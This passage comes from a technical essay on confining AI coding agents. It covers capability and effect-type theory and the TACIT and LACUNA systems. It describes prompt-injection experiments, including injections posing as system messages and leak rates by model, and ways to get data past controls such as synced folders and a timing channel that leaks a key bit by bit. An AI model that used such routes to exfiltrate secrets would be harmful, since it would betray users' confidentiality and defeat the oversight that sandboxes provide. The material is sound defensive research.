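The colleague's computer can therefore receive the password, although it has no permission to open the settings file and the agent has no permission to use the network. This happens only if the agent copies the password into its notes. Bishop and Snyder add that having a copy is not quite the same as having access to the original, because the copy may be incomplete and won't reflect later changes.

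Their main theorem also shows how to block the transfer. Information can pass between two passive objects, such as the notes and the server, only if some program carries it. If the agent writes its notes where the sync program can't read them, that program can't carry them to the server. Cordon's shadow copy of a project has this effect until Cordon applies the changes.

### What a rule about location leaves out

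Miller compares several sets of rights that one could consult before adopting a policy such as "the agent must never affect the server". Four of them matter most here:

| Set | What it contains | Is it safe to rely on? |
|---|---|---|
| CP, current permissions | What the program may do directly now | No, because it leaves out indirect effects |
| EA, eventual authority | Everything the program will be able to cause | Yes, but computing it is intractable |
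| BA, bound based on behaviour | What it could cause, given what we know about some other programs | Yes |
| TA, bound based on connections | What it could cause if other programs did anything they are able to do | Yes, but it rules out many harmless arrangements |

The sets are nested:

CP ⊆ EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

A program can't cause an effect that is missing from BA or TA, because that effect is also missing from EA. If an effect is missing only from CP, the program may still be able to cause it through another program.

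A rule that allows any action whose direct effects stay on the machine depends only on CP, which is the easiest set to check but which Miller classifies as unsafe for this purpose. Switching to TA would be safe but impractical, because the developer would have to approve nearly everything. On an ordinary laptop, the developer's other programs can read the project and use the network, so almost any edit might have outside effects through one of them.

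BA is more useful because it accounts for what other programs do. It can distinguish an edit in a synced folder, which needs a check beforehand, from a commit, whose check can wait until the push. But BA is safe only if the assumptions about the other programs are right. In the cases that Pillar Security reported, a designer who assumed that the trusted programs outside the sandbox only displayed the agent's files would have calculated too small a set.

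These definitions cover only the intended ways for programs to interact. Miller and Shapiro explicitly leave out covert channels like those Lampson described.

### Can a right ever reach a given program?

In the sync example, data moved but permissions stayed the same. Programs can also pass rights to each other, so a program without network access might later receive it. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm can predict such a change.

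One model of access control represents a system's permissions as a table called the access matrix. The table has a row for each subject (an active program or user) and a column for each object (a file or another subject), and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. The system also has a fixed set of commands. A command can check that certain rights are present, then add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read it.

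A command leaks a right r if it adds r to a cell that didn't contain it. Write Q₀ ⊢* Q if some sequence of commands turns the starting table Q₀ into Q. Then:

Q₀ is unsafe for r ⇔ there is a Q such that Q₀ ⊢* Q and some command leaks r from Q

A leak in this sense may be harmless, as when someone shares a file with a colleague. To make the test informative, Harrison and colleagues suggest first removing the subjects the owner trusts not to pass the right on.

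They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting table. Their proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of permissions. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself. Commands reproduce the machine's moves. The system leaks one particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm that decided safety would also solve the halting problem.

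A particular system can still be proved safe despite the theorem. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the theorem as ruling this out, and they cite at least three protection systems for which an algorithm can decide safety. Harrison and colleagues gave such an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. They considered this case unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the original proof of how hard this case is. An algorithm also exists for systems whose commands can't create anything, but in general it would probably take exponential time.

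### A system with a fast answer

The take-grant model fixes the rules for passing rights, which makes it possible to test subject security quickly. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a test whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the system. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) restates and extends this result.

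The model is a graph in which an arrow from x to y, labelled with rights, shows what x may do to y. The "take" right lets x copy any right that y has, and the "grant" right lets x give y any right that x has. A subject can also create something new, with any rights over it, or remove some of its own rights. The model allows no other changes.

Suppose an agent has the grant right over a helper program, and the helper has the right to send data to a server:

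agent —grant→ helper —send→ server

The agent can give rights to the helper but can't take any from it. It might seem that the right to send could never travel back to the agent, but four steps are enough:

1. The agent creates a new object, a box, and receives take and grant rights over it.
2. The agent gives the helper the grant right over the box.
3. The helper gives the box the right to send to the server.
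4. The agent takes that right from the box.

In a graph that contains only subjects, the general test ignores the direction of the arrows. A program p can obtain the rights α over q if and only if two conditions hold:

- Some programs s₁, …, sₙ already have rights over q that together include all of α.
- A path of take or grant arrows, pointing either way, connects p to each sᵢ.

A computer can check both conditions by following the arrows. A more complicated version covers graphs that also contain passive objects such as files.

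This test assumes that every program cooperates. In the example, the helper must carry out the third step, which a well-designed helper would refuse to do. Snyder therefore defines stealing, in which a program obtains a right without any original holder granting it to anyone. To steal the right to send, the agent would first have to obtain the take right over the helper. No program in the example has that right to pass on, so the agent can't steal anything.

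The fast test applies only to systems that pass rights by exactly these rules, which an ordinary laptop doesn't do. But a designer can make the question easier by limiting how an agent's rights can change. If nothing can add to them, the agent will never have permissions it lacks now. Claude Code's auto mode does some of this by blocking changes to the agent's own permissions and not trusting remotes that the agent adds. Stored tokens are a gap, because an agent that reads one gains rights that the laptop's permission tables don't list. With fixed permissions, the agent could still send the password through the sync program.

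### Capsicum and WebAssembly

Capsicum, which Robert Watson and colleagues at Cambridge and Google presented in 2010, adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. A program opens the files and connections it needs, then enters capability mode. From then on it can't use global names, such as file paths, network addresses or the identification numbers of other processes. It can still use what it already has open, and can open files inside a folder if it has a capability for that folder. Neither the program nor any program it starts can leave capability mode.

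Watson and colleagues give the example of tcpdump, which records network traffic and prints it in readable form. It usually needs an administrator's rights to start recording, and then it interprets data from strangers. A bug in the code that interprets this data could let an attacker use all the program's rights. Because tcpdump opens almost everything it needs at the start, Watson and colleagues could confine it by adding two lines of code just before its main loop. An attacker who took over the program after that could still read the traffic and corrupt the output, but couldn't open the user's other files.

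The change also stopped tcpdump from looking up the names that belong to numerical addresses, because capability mode blocked it from contacting a name server. A user can turn the lookups off, or a separate program can do them. Watson and colleagues also found that tcpdump could still access input from the user's terminal, so they added a few more lines of code to restrict that access.

Programs that open files as they run take more work to confine. Watson and colleagues split the compression program gzip into a part that opens files and a confined part that compresses them, which added roughly 400 lines of code. The Chromium browser, though far larger, needed only about 100 lines because its developers had already divided it into separate processes.

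WebAssembly's system interface, WASI, is a more recent design along the same lines. WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, originally for web browsers, and WASI lets these programs run outside a browser. A WebAssembly program has no direct access to the operating system and can call only functions supplied by its host, the program that runs it. The host typically opens certain folders in advance, and the program can use only files inside them. WASI 0.2, released in January 2024, added standard interfaces for network connections and web requests, which a host can leave out.

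WASI avoids the need to add capability mode to an existing program, but somebody has to compile it for WebAssembly. Version 0.2 also has no standard way for one program to start another, and starting programs is most of what a coding agent's shell does.

Capsicum and WASI both restrict a program's permissions, but a restricted program can still cause effects outside the machine. For example, if tcpdump runs under Capsicum and can't open a connection, but saves its recording of network traffic in a synced folder, the sync software will copy the recording to other machines.

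### Full shells and narrower tools

The main objection to capabilities for coding agents is that these agents are useful because their shell has the user's full rights. The agent can run whatever compiler, test program or deployment script a project uses, including a script a colleague wrote yesterday. Most of these programs expect to open files by name, so they would fail in Capsicum's capability mode until somebody adapted them. The comparison of the two copying commands supports the objection, because a program that receives only names needs enough access to open any file the user might name. Asking the developer to choose the files for each command would bring back the constant prompts.

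People who build narrower tools respond that the agent doesn't need an unrestricted shell. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, agree that overly strict controls block legitimate work. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes short Scala programs that can act only through capabilities the developer provides. The compiler records capabilities in types and rejects a program that would use any capability the developer hasn't provided. Planted instructions may still influence what the agent writes, but they can't give its code additional capabilities. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance.

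*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to agents whose code also controls how the agent itself runs. The model's code can use only the variables and functions, including tools, that are available at the point where it runs. With a capable model, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks in the benchmark τ²-bench, about as many as an ordinary agent.

Despite this result, the objection still partly holds, because the tasks in τ²-bench simulate customer service, where the developer knows in advance which tools the agent will need. In a software project, the agent may need a program that nobody expected. TACIT can provide a capability for starting other programs, but the compiler checks only the code that the agent submits. If that code starts the project's tests, the tests have whatever rights the operating system gives them, so a sandbox has to limit those rights.

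An agent with narrow tools can still cause effects through other programs. In one of Odersky and colleagues' examples, an agent compares confidential contracts. It can read a document database, compare texts, send text to a language model that has no tools of its own, and write a summary to one file. The agent's code can't send the contracts anywhere else. But if the summary is in a synced folder, the sync program will upload it, and the compiler has no information about the sync program.

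## Effect systems: when a side effect counts as local

TACIT's compiler uses types to record what a piece of code can act on. Programming language researchers began recording side effects in types in the 1980s, and they needed a rule for effects that can't be observed from outside a computation. Their rule defines exactly when a side effect is local, based on who can observe it, regardless of whether it stays on the machine.

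David Gifford and John Lucassen proposed effect systems in 1986. An expression is any piece of code that produces a value, and its type describes the kind of value, such as a whole number or text. *Types and Effects* (Lucassen, 1987) also gives every expression an effect, which describes the side effects it may have. Effects refer to regions, which are named parts of the program's memory. If one call reads only region A and another writes only region B, their effects show that they can't interfere, so the compiler can let them run in either order or at the same time.

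A compiler often can't tell in advance which function a call will run, because programs can store functions in variables and pass them to other functions. Lucassen therefore made the effect part of the function's type. The type carries a description of the effect to every place that might call the function, even in separately compiled code. MCP's hints have a similar purpose, but a server can supply false ones, whereas a compiler checks a function's effects against its code.

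### Regions and the effects of functions

Talpin and Jouvelot (1992), in *Polymorphic type, region and effect inference*, present an algorithm that works out types, regions and effects, so the programmer doesn't have to write them. Their small language has three operations on memory:

| Operation | What it does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| new | Creates a cell in region ρ and stores a value in it | init(ρ) |
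| get | Reads the cell | read(ρ) |
| set | Replaces the value in the cell | write(ρ) |

The algorithm's results have the form

E ⊢ e : τ, σ

This means that if the surrounding variables have the types listed in E, the expression e has type τ and at most the effects σ. Effects add up, so if e has the effects σ and produces a reference to a cell in region ρ, evaluating e and then reading the cell has the effects σ ∪ read(ρ).

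Defining a function has no effect, because its code doesn't run yet. The function's type holds the effects until something calls it. A function that takes a whole number, reads a cell in ρ and returns a whole number has the type

integer —read(ρ)→ integer

Talpin and Jouvelot use the term "latent" for the effect written on the arrow in a function's type. The commands in a build server's file also have latent effects, but no type lists them.

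### When an effect can be left out

Suppose a function adds up a list of numbers. It creates a cell containing zero, adds each number to the cell and returns the final value. The calculation has the type integer and the effects init(ρ) ∪ read(ρ) ∪ write(ρ). But callers can't tell that the function used a cell, and nothing can reach the cell once the function has finished.

Effect masking is the rule that lets the compiler leave out such effects. Talpin and Jouvelot state the condition precisely. An effect on a region is invisible from outside an expression if the region appears neither in the types of the surrounding variables that the expression uses nor in the type of its result. If regions(E) and regions(τ) are the regions that appear in those types, then:

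visible effects = the effects in σ on any region ρ in regions(E) ∪ regions(τ)

For the sum, ρ appears in neither set. No visible effects are left, and the function counts as pure, meaning free of side effects.

The two parts of the condition cover different ways the rest of the program could access the cell. If the function had added the numbers to a cell that another part of the program had already created, that cell's region would appear in the type of a surrounding variable. The other part of the program could read the new total, so the effect would not count as local.

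Talpin and Jouvelot's example of a counter shows why the result matters too. A function takes a starting value, creates a counter and returns a second function, which adds a number to the counter and returns the new total. The whole thing has the type

integer —init(ρ)→ (integer —read(ρ) ∪ write(ρ)→ integer)

If the counter starts at 0 and a program calls the second function with 5 twice, it gets 5 and then 10. The program never handles the counter directly, but it can observe the counter through the values it gets back. Since ρ appears in the type of the result, the effect system can't mask the reads and writes.

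Compilers can use the rule to decide when to free memory. In another of their examples, a program fills a temporary list with the numbers from 1 to 10 and computes a second list from it. The first list's region appears nowhere outside the calculation, so the compiler can put that list in memory that is freed as soon as the calculation ends. *The type and effect discipline* (Talpin and Jouvelot, 1992) made the distinction between observable and hidden effects part of type inference.

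### Haskell's runST

Haskell, a language whose functions are normally pure, has a well-known version of this rule. John Launchbury and Simon Peyton Jones introduced it in 1994 as a function called runST, with the type

runST : (for every s, ST s a) → a

"ST s a" is the type of a calculation that may use changeable memory labelled s and returns a value of type a. The label s works roughly like a region. The calculation must have this type for every possible s, so nothing outside it can depend on a particular label.

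The sum with a changeable cell has the type "ST s Int" for every s. The result type, Int, doesn't contain s, so runST returns an ordinary number and the rest of the program can treat the calculation as pure. Code that returns the cell itself has the type "ST s (STRef s Int)". Its result type contains s, which has no meaning outside the calculation, so the compiler rejects the program. Talpin and Jouvelot's system would accept a program that returns its counter, but would keep the effects in the program's type.

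In 2018, Amin Timany and colleagues proved that runST hides changeable memory properly in a language that models this part of Haskell. A calculation inside runST doesn't depend on what else is in memory, and equivalences programmers expect of pure code still hold.

### Why input and output can't be hidden this way

Masking works for memory because a program can reach a cell only through a reference, and the reference's type names the cell's region. If no type outside mentions the region, no code outside can access the cell. This reasoning doesn't apply to files, because any program that runs with the user's rights can open a file by name, and the types don't cover those other programs.

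Something outside the program may read a temporary file even if the file exists for only one second. If the file is in a synced folder, the sync program can upload it before the code that created it deletes it. A message sent to the screen or the network is meant for a reader outside the program. Haskell gives input and output their own type, IO, and has no safe equivalent of runST for turning an IO computation into a pure value.

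TACIT follows the same principle. Its file function opens a folder while one block of code runs. The compiler stops the block from returning the folder's capability, much as Haskell's compiler stops code from returning the cell. But opening the folder still counts as an effect, because the file function also requires a general capability for input and output. Odersky and colleagues explain that without this requirement, an agent could open a folder inside a supposedly pure function and write a secret to that folder.

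### Capture sets

TACIT uses Scala's capture checking, which tracks capabilities in types instead of effects on regions. A type of the form

T^{x₁, …, xₙ}

describes a value of type T that can use at most the capabilities x₁ to xₙ. The list in braces is the capture set. If f is the capability for a file, a function that writes a text to that file has the type

String ->{f} Unit

A value that uses other values takes on their capabilities, so a logger that writes to f and to the console has the capture set {f, console}. A function of type "String -> Unit", where Unit means that the function returns nothing useful, has no capture set and is therefore pure. The compiler rejects a file-writing function where the program requires a pure one.

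A capture set describes effects if code can cause them only through capabilities. Capsicum and WASI also limit which capabilities a program can hold, but they apply the limit to the whole program while it runs. Types let a compiler check a single function before the program runs and require it to hold no capabilities, even if the code around it holds many. Odersky and colleagues call this local purity.

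Older effect systems were awkward for programmers because they required extra notation. For example, the type of a function that applies another function to every item in a list had to mention the other function's effects. Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2025), in *What's in the Box*, designed a version of capture checking that avoids most of this notation. They converted Scala's standard collections library, about 30,000 lines, by changing under 5% of the lines, and almost 90% of the function signatures stayed the same. They also proved the core of the system sound in the proof-checking language Lean.

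### Using a secret without seeing it

TACIT uses local purity to let an agent work with secrets that it can't read. When the agent's program opens a file in a folder marked as classified, it receives the contents in a wrapper called Classified. Taking the contents out requires a capability that the agent doesn't have. The program can still apply a function to them with an operation called map:

map : (T -> U) → Classified[U]

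Calling map on a wrapped value applies a function to it and returns another wrapped value. The function must be pure. It may not change anything outside its own scope, but it can use a temporary counter of its own, as in the masked sum. Removing the spaces around a key is allowed. In one of the benchmark runs, an agent's program tried to print a GitHub key from inside map. The compiler found that the function used the capability for output and rejected the program before any of it ran.

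When the agent prints a wrapped value, its model receives only a placeholder, while the real text appears on the user's terminal. The same is true of anything the agent derives from the secret. If it requests the length of a classified summary, for example, only the user sees the number.

TACIT thus addresses a disclosure that the local rule leaves out, in which the company that runs the model receives the contents of every file the agent reads. A sandbox can't prevent this, because the agent may both read the file and contact the model, and only the flow of data from one to the other is a problem. If the task requires a model to read the text, the agent's program can pass the wrapped value to a second, trusted model that runs locally and returns a wrapped answer.

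The wrapper protects only the files that somebody has marked. For ordinary files, the agent's program requests access to a folder, a set of commands or a set of web hosts, and TACIT's library blocks anything outside the request. The program itself chooses what to request, so the protection depends on which requests the library allows.

### What the guarantee rests on

The compiler must be able to track every capability the code uses, but some features of ordinary Scala can hide them. A type cast, for example, lets the programmer override the type the compiler gave a value, and reflection lets a program look up functions by name while it runs. TACIT compiles the agent's code in safe mode, which forbids both. Safe mode also tracks changes to memory and blocks global functions that have untracked effects, such as the usual print function.

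Some library code needs the forbidden features for harmless reasons. Odersky and colleagues describe a cache that stores a function's earlier results in untracked memory to avoid recomputing them. The cache changes memory but doesn't change the function's results, provided it holds only earlier results and the function always returns the same result for the same input. A programmer can mark such a module as safe after verifying these conditions. The same argument justifies effect masking, but here the programmer makes the argument and the compiler accepts it without checking it.

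Odersky and colleagues treat the cloud model and any text the agent reads as hostile. They trust the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the system that runs the compiled code, and any local model. The types guarantee that the agent's program can't use the local model to cause other effects. They can't guarantee that the service running the model deletes each text before it answers the next request. If the service kept a confidential contract as context, a later answer to an ordinary question could reveal part of the contract.

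Exceptions, which are errors that interrupt a program, also need separate treatment, because a function inside map could raise one with the secret in its error message. Safe mode can't forbid exceptions, since division by zero or a lack of memory can cause them anywhere. TACIT instead catches them while the program runs and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any other secret. However, in one version of TACIT, the agent receives no sign that a function inside map has failed, even when the code is harmless, and the user gets an empty answer. The agent's instructions therefore include a warning never to raise exceptions there.

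### Whether secrets leaked

For their main safety test, Odersky and colleagues built a small Scala project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 legitimate tasks, such as listing the functions of a web service or summarising a classified incident report, and combined each with ten prompt injections. Some injections were disguised as system messages or described the secrets as mere test data, and others contained ready-made code for reading them. In 11 further tasks, the user asked for the secrets, directly or while posing as someone with authority. Each model ran every case twice, once with the secrets in the wrapper and once with them as plain text.

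| Model | Secrets | Leaks in 120 runs with injections | Leaks in 11 malicious requests | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 0 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain text | 0 | 2 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain text | 3 | 8 | 88.3% |

A run counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output. The wrapper is designed to make this impossible, so the absence of leaks with it mainly confirms that the implementation works. In the plain-text runs, the results depended heavily on the model. Sonnet resisted every injection, but MiniMax leaked the secrets in most of the malicious requests.

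Sonnet completed more tasks when it couldn't read the secrets. Odersky and colleagues suggest that this comes from their set-up. Sonnet often exceeded the limit on time or turns, and when it noticed an injection, it sometimes stopped to warn the user. Some of the tasks recorded as failures with plain text may therefore have been cases of sensible caution.

TACIT was also tested on AgentDojo's four simulated settings: banking, office work, Slack and travel. Of 1,926 attacks on two models, one succeeded by AgentDojo's measure. In that case, the user had asked the agent to book one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the mention of the other hotel counted as a success for the attacker.

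TACIT's effect on an agent's usefulness is harder to judge, because TACIT was compared with another defence, CaMeL, and not with an unprotected agent. CaMeL tracks where data came from while a program runs. Odersky and colleagues describe the two as comparable, which is true in some settings. With OpenAI's o4-mini, however, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1.4%.

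The agent's instructions for AgentDojo also tell it to keep functions inside map pure "when possible" and mention side effects there, so this version may enforce local purity less strictly than the main test did. If so, its good results come partly from keeping hostile text away from the agent's main model.

### Whether typed code makes agents worse

A strict type system could make an agent safe but useless if models can't write code that the compiler accepts. Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench's customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs from GitHub projects. The percentages are the shares of tasks the agent solved, averaged over ten runs for τ²-bench.

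| Task set and model | Ordinary tool calls | TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| Airline, MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| Airline, DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| Shop, gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| Shop, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| Shop, DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

TACIT was slightly better in all six customer-service comparisons. Odersky and colleagues credit the structured results that the typed tools return and the compiler's error messages, which show the model what to fix. On τ²-bench, only 0.3% to 7.9% of programs needed another attempt because of compiler errors, and one or two more attempts were usually enough. Many of the errors had nothing to do with safety. In one example, Scala read a dollar sign in a price as the start of a variable name.

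TACIT solved five fewer of the 300 software bugs, which are the tasks closest to a coding agent's usual work. This difference is too small to show that TACIT is worse, but the result comes from only one model. Odersky and colleagues think the drop occurred because programming relies heavily on the shell, and common shell patterns are harder to express through their library.

### The limits that its designers report

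The compiler doesn't check other programs that the agent's code starts, and TACIT's only protection against them is a list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. Yet one of their examples of a safe command is sbt, Scala's build tool, which can run a project's tests.

Timing is another gap, one that Lampson would have called a covert channel. A function inside map could run for a long time if the first bit of a key is 1 and finish at once if it is 0. The agent could learn that bit from the delay, although the function is pure. Odersky and colleagues speak of a single bit, but repeated calls would reveal more. A random key of 40 characters, each from a set of 64, contains

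40 × log₂ 64 = 240 bits

so 240 such calls could reveal all of it. Masking has the same limit, because nobody can see the hidden cell, but anybody can notice how long the calculation took.

The type system also doesn't check whether the agent does the right thing. An agent with permission to edit the login page can break it with code that passes the type checker.

Someone also has to write the typed tools. The shared part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, written once for all uses. Each airline or shop needed a few hundred more lines to describe its tools, about as many as the ordinary descriptions they replace. Writing the shared part requires knowledge of capture checking, still an experimental feature of Scala. Agents can help write the tool descriptions, but a person should review them before the agent starts, because they determine what it can do. For customer service, this seems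 a modest amount of work. A software project may use dozens of command-line programs, and writing a typed version of each would be far more work.

### Excluding a whole kind of effect

A capture set lists particular capabilities, such as one file or one connection. It can't express "anything except the network". *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible in Scala by arranging kinds of capability in a tree, so that a type can include or exclude a whole branch.

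Pham and colleagues take their main examples from Scala's standard library. One part of the library runs code on whichever thread is free. A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a program carries out at the same time. Such code mustn't use anything tied to a particular thread. The new notation for this rule is "any.except[ThreadLocal]". If other programmers later add new kinds of capability under ThreadLocal, the existing rule excludes them automatically. Pham and colleagues proved in Lean that the system is sound.

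They don't apply it to agents, but the notation could express the direct reading of the local rule. With a branch for network access, the type

() ->{any.except[Network]} Unit

would accept a program that edits files and reject one that opens a connection. Like the direct reading itself, it would miss a synced folder, unless somebody classified that folder as a form of network access.

### Checking an action before any of it runs

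LACUNA, the related system in which the agent's code also controls how the agent runs, checks each piece of code as a whole before running any of it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a program that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the caller expects a number. Without this check, the balance would change before the error appeared. LACUNA rejects the whole program, so the balance stays at 100. This prevents a half-finished action, which can be worse than finishing it or not starting. The check catches only errors the compiler can find, so code that passes can still fail halfway for other reasons.

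LACUNA reduced agents' performance more than TACIT did. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA scored 76.0% on τ²-bench, compared with 90.0% for the ordinary agent on the same tasks. That gap of 14 percentage points is substantial, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two as on par. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had trouble writing valid Scala, and the compiler rejected 89% of its programs for the telecom tasks.

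Eight of 1,898 prompt injections from AgentDojo succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that LACUNA, like other capability systems, can't stop an attacker from getting the model to misuse a capability that the task needs.

### What a shell and a shared disk lack

For an effect to stay hidden, something must account for every effect of the code, and nothing unaccounted for may be able to read what the code changed. Programming languages can meet both conditions because the compiler sees all the code that could reach a cell of memory. A coding agent's usual surroundings meet neither:

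| Where the effect happens | Is every effect accounted for? | Who else could observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| A changeable cell inside runST | Yes, by its type | Nobody, apart from the time it takes |
| A wrapped secret in TACIT | Yes, apart from timing, if the trusted parts work | The local model's service, if it keeps what it reads |
| A file that a shell command changes | No, because the command can start any program | Any program with the user's rights, including sync and backup software |

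An accurate effect type for the shell would be as uninformative as an accurate MCP label for it. The shared file system is a problem even when the types do record the code's effects, as in the sync program.

An operating system can provide some of the guarantees that effect types would. If an agent works in a container that has no network and shares no folders with the rest of the machine, other programs have no ordinary way to read its files. When the agent finishes and the system deletes the container, the temporary build files, the test database and the abandoned edits are deleted too. Nobody has to analyse the shell commands to establish that their effects were local, because the container kept other programs from seeing them.

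The fixed login page can't disappear in this way, because it is the result the developer asked for. Under the masking rule, its region appears in the type of the result, so changes to it stay visible however well the container is isolated. The same applies to anything else delivered with the page. If the agent writes a database password into a settings file for its tests, that effect is hidden if the file disappears with the container, but visible if the agent includes the file in its commit.
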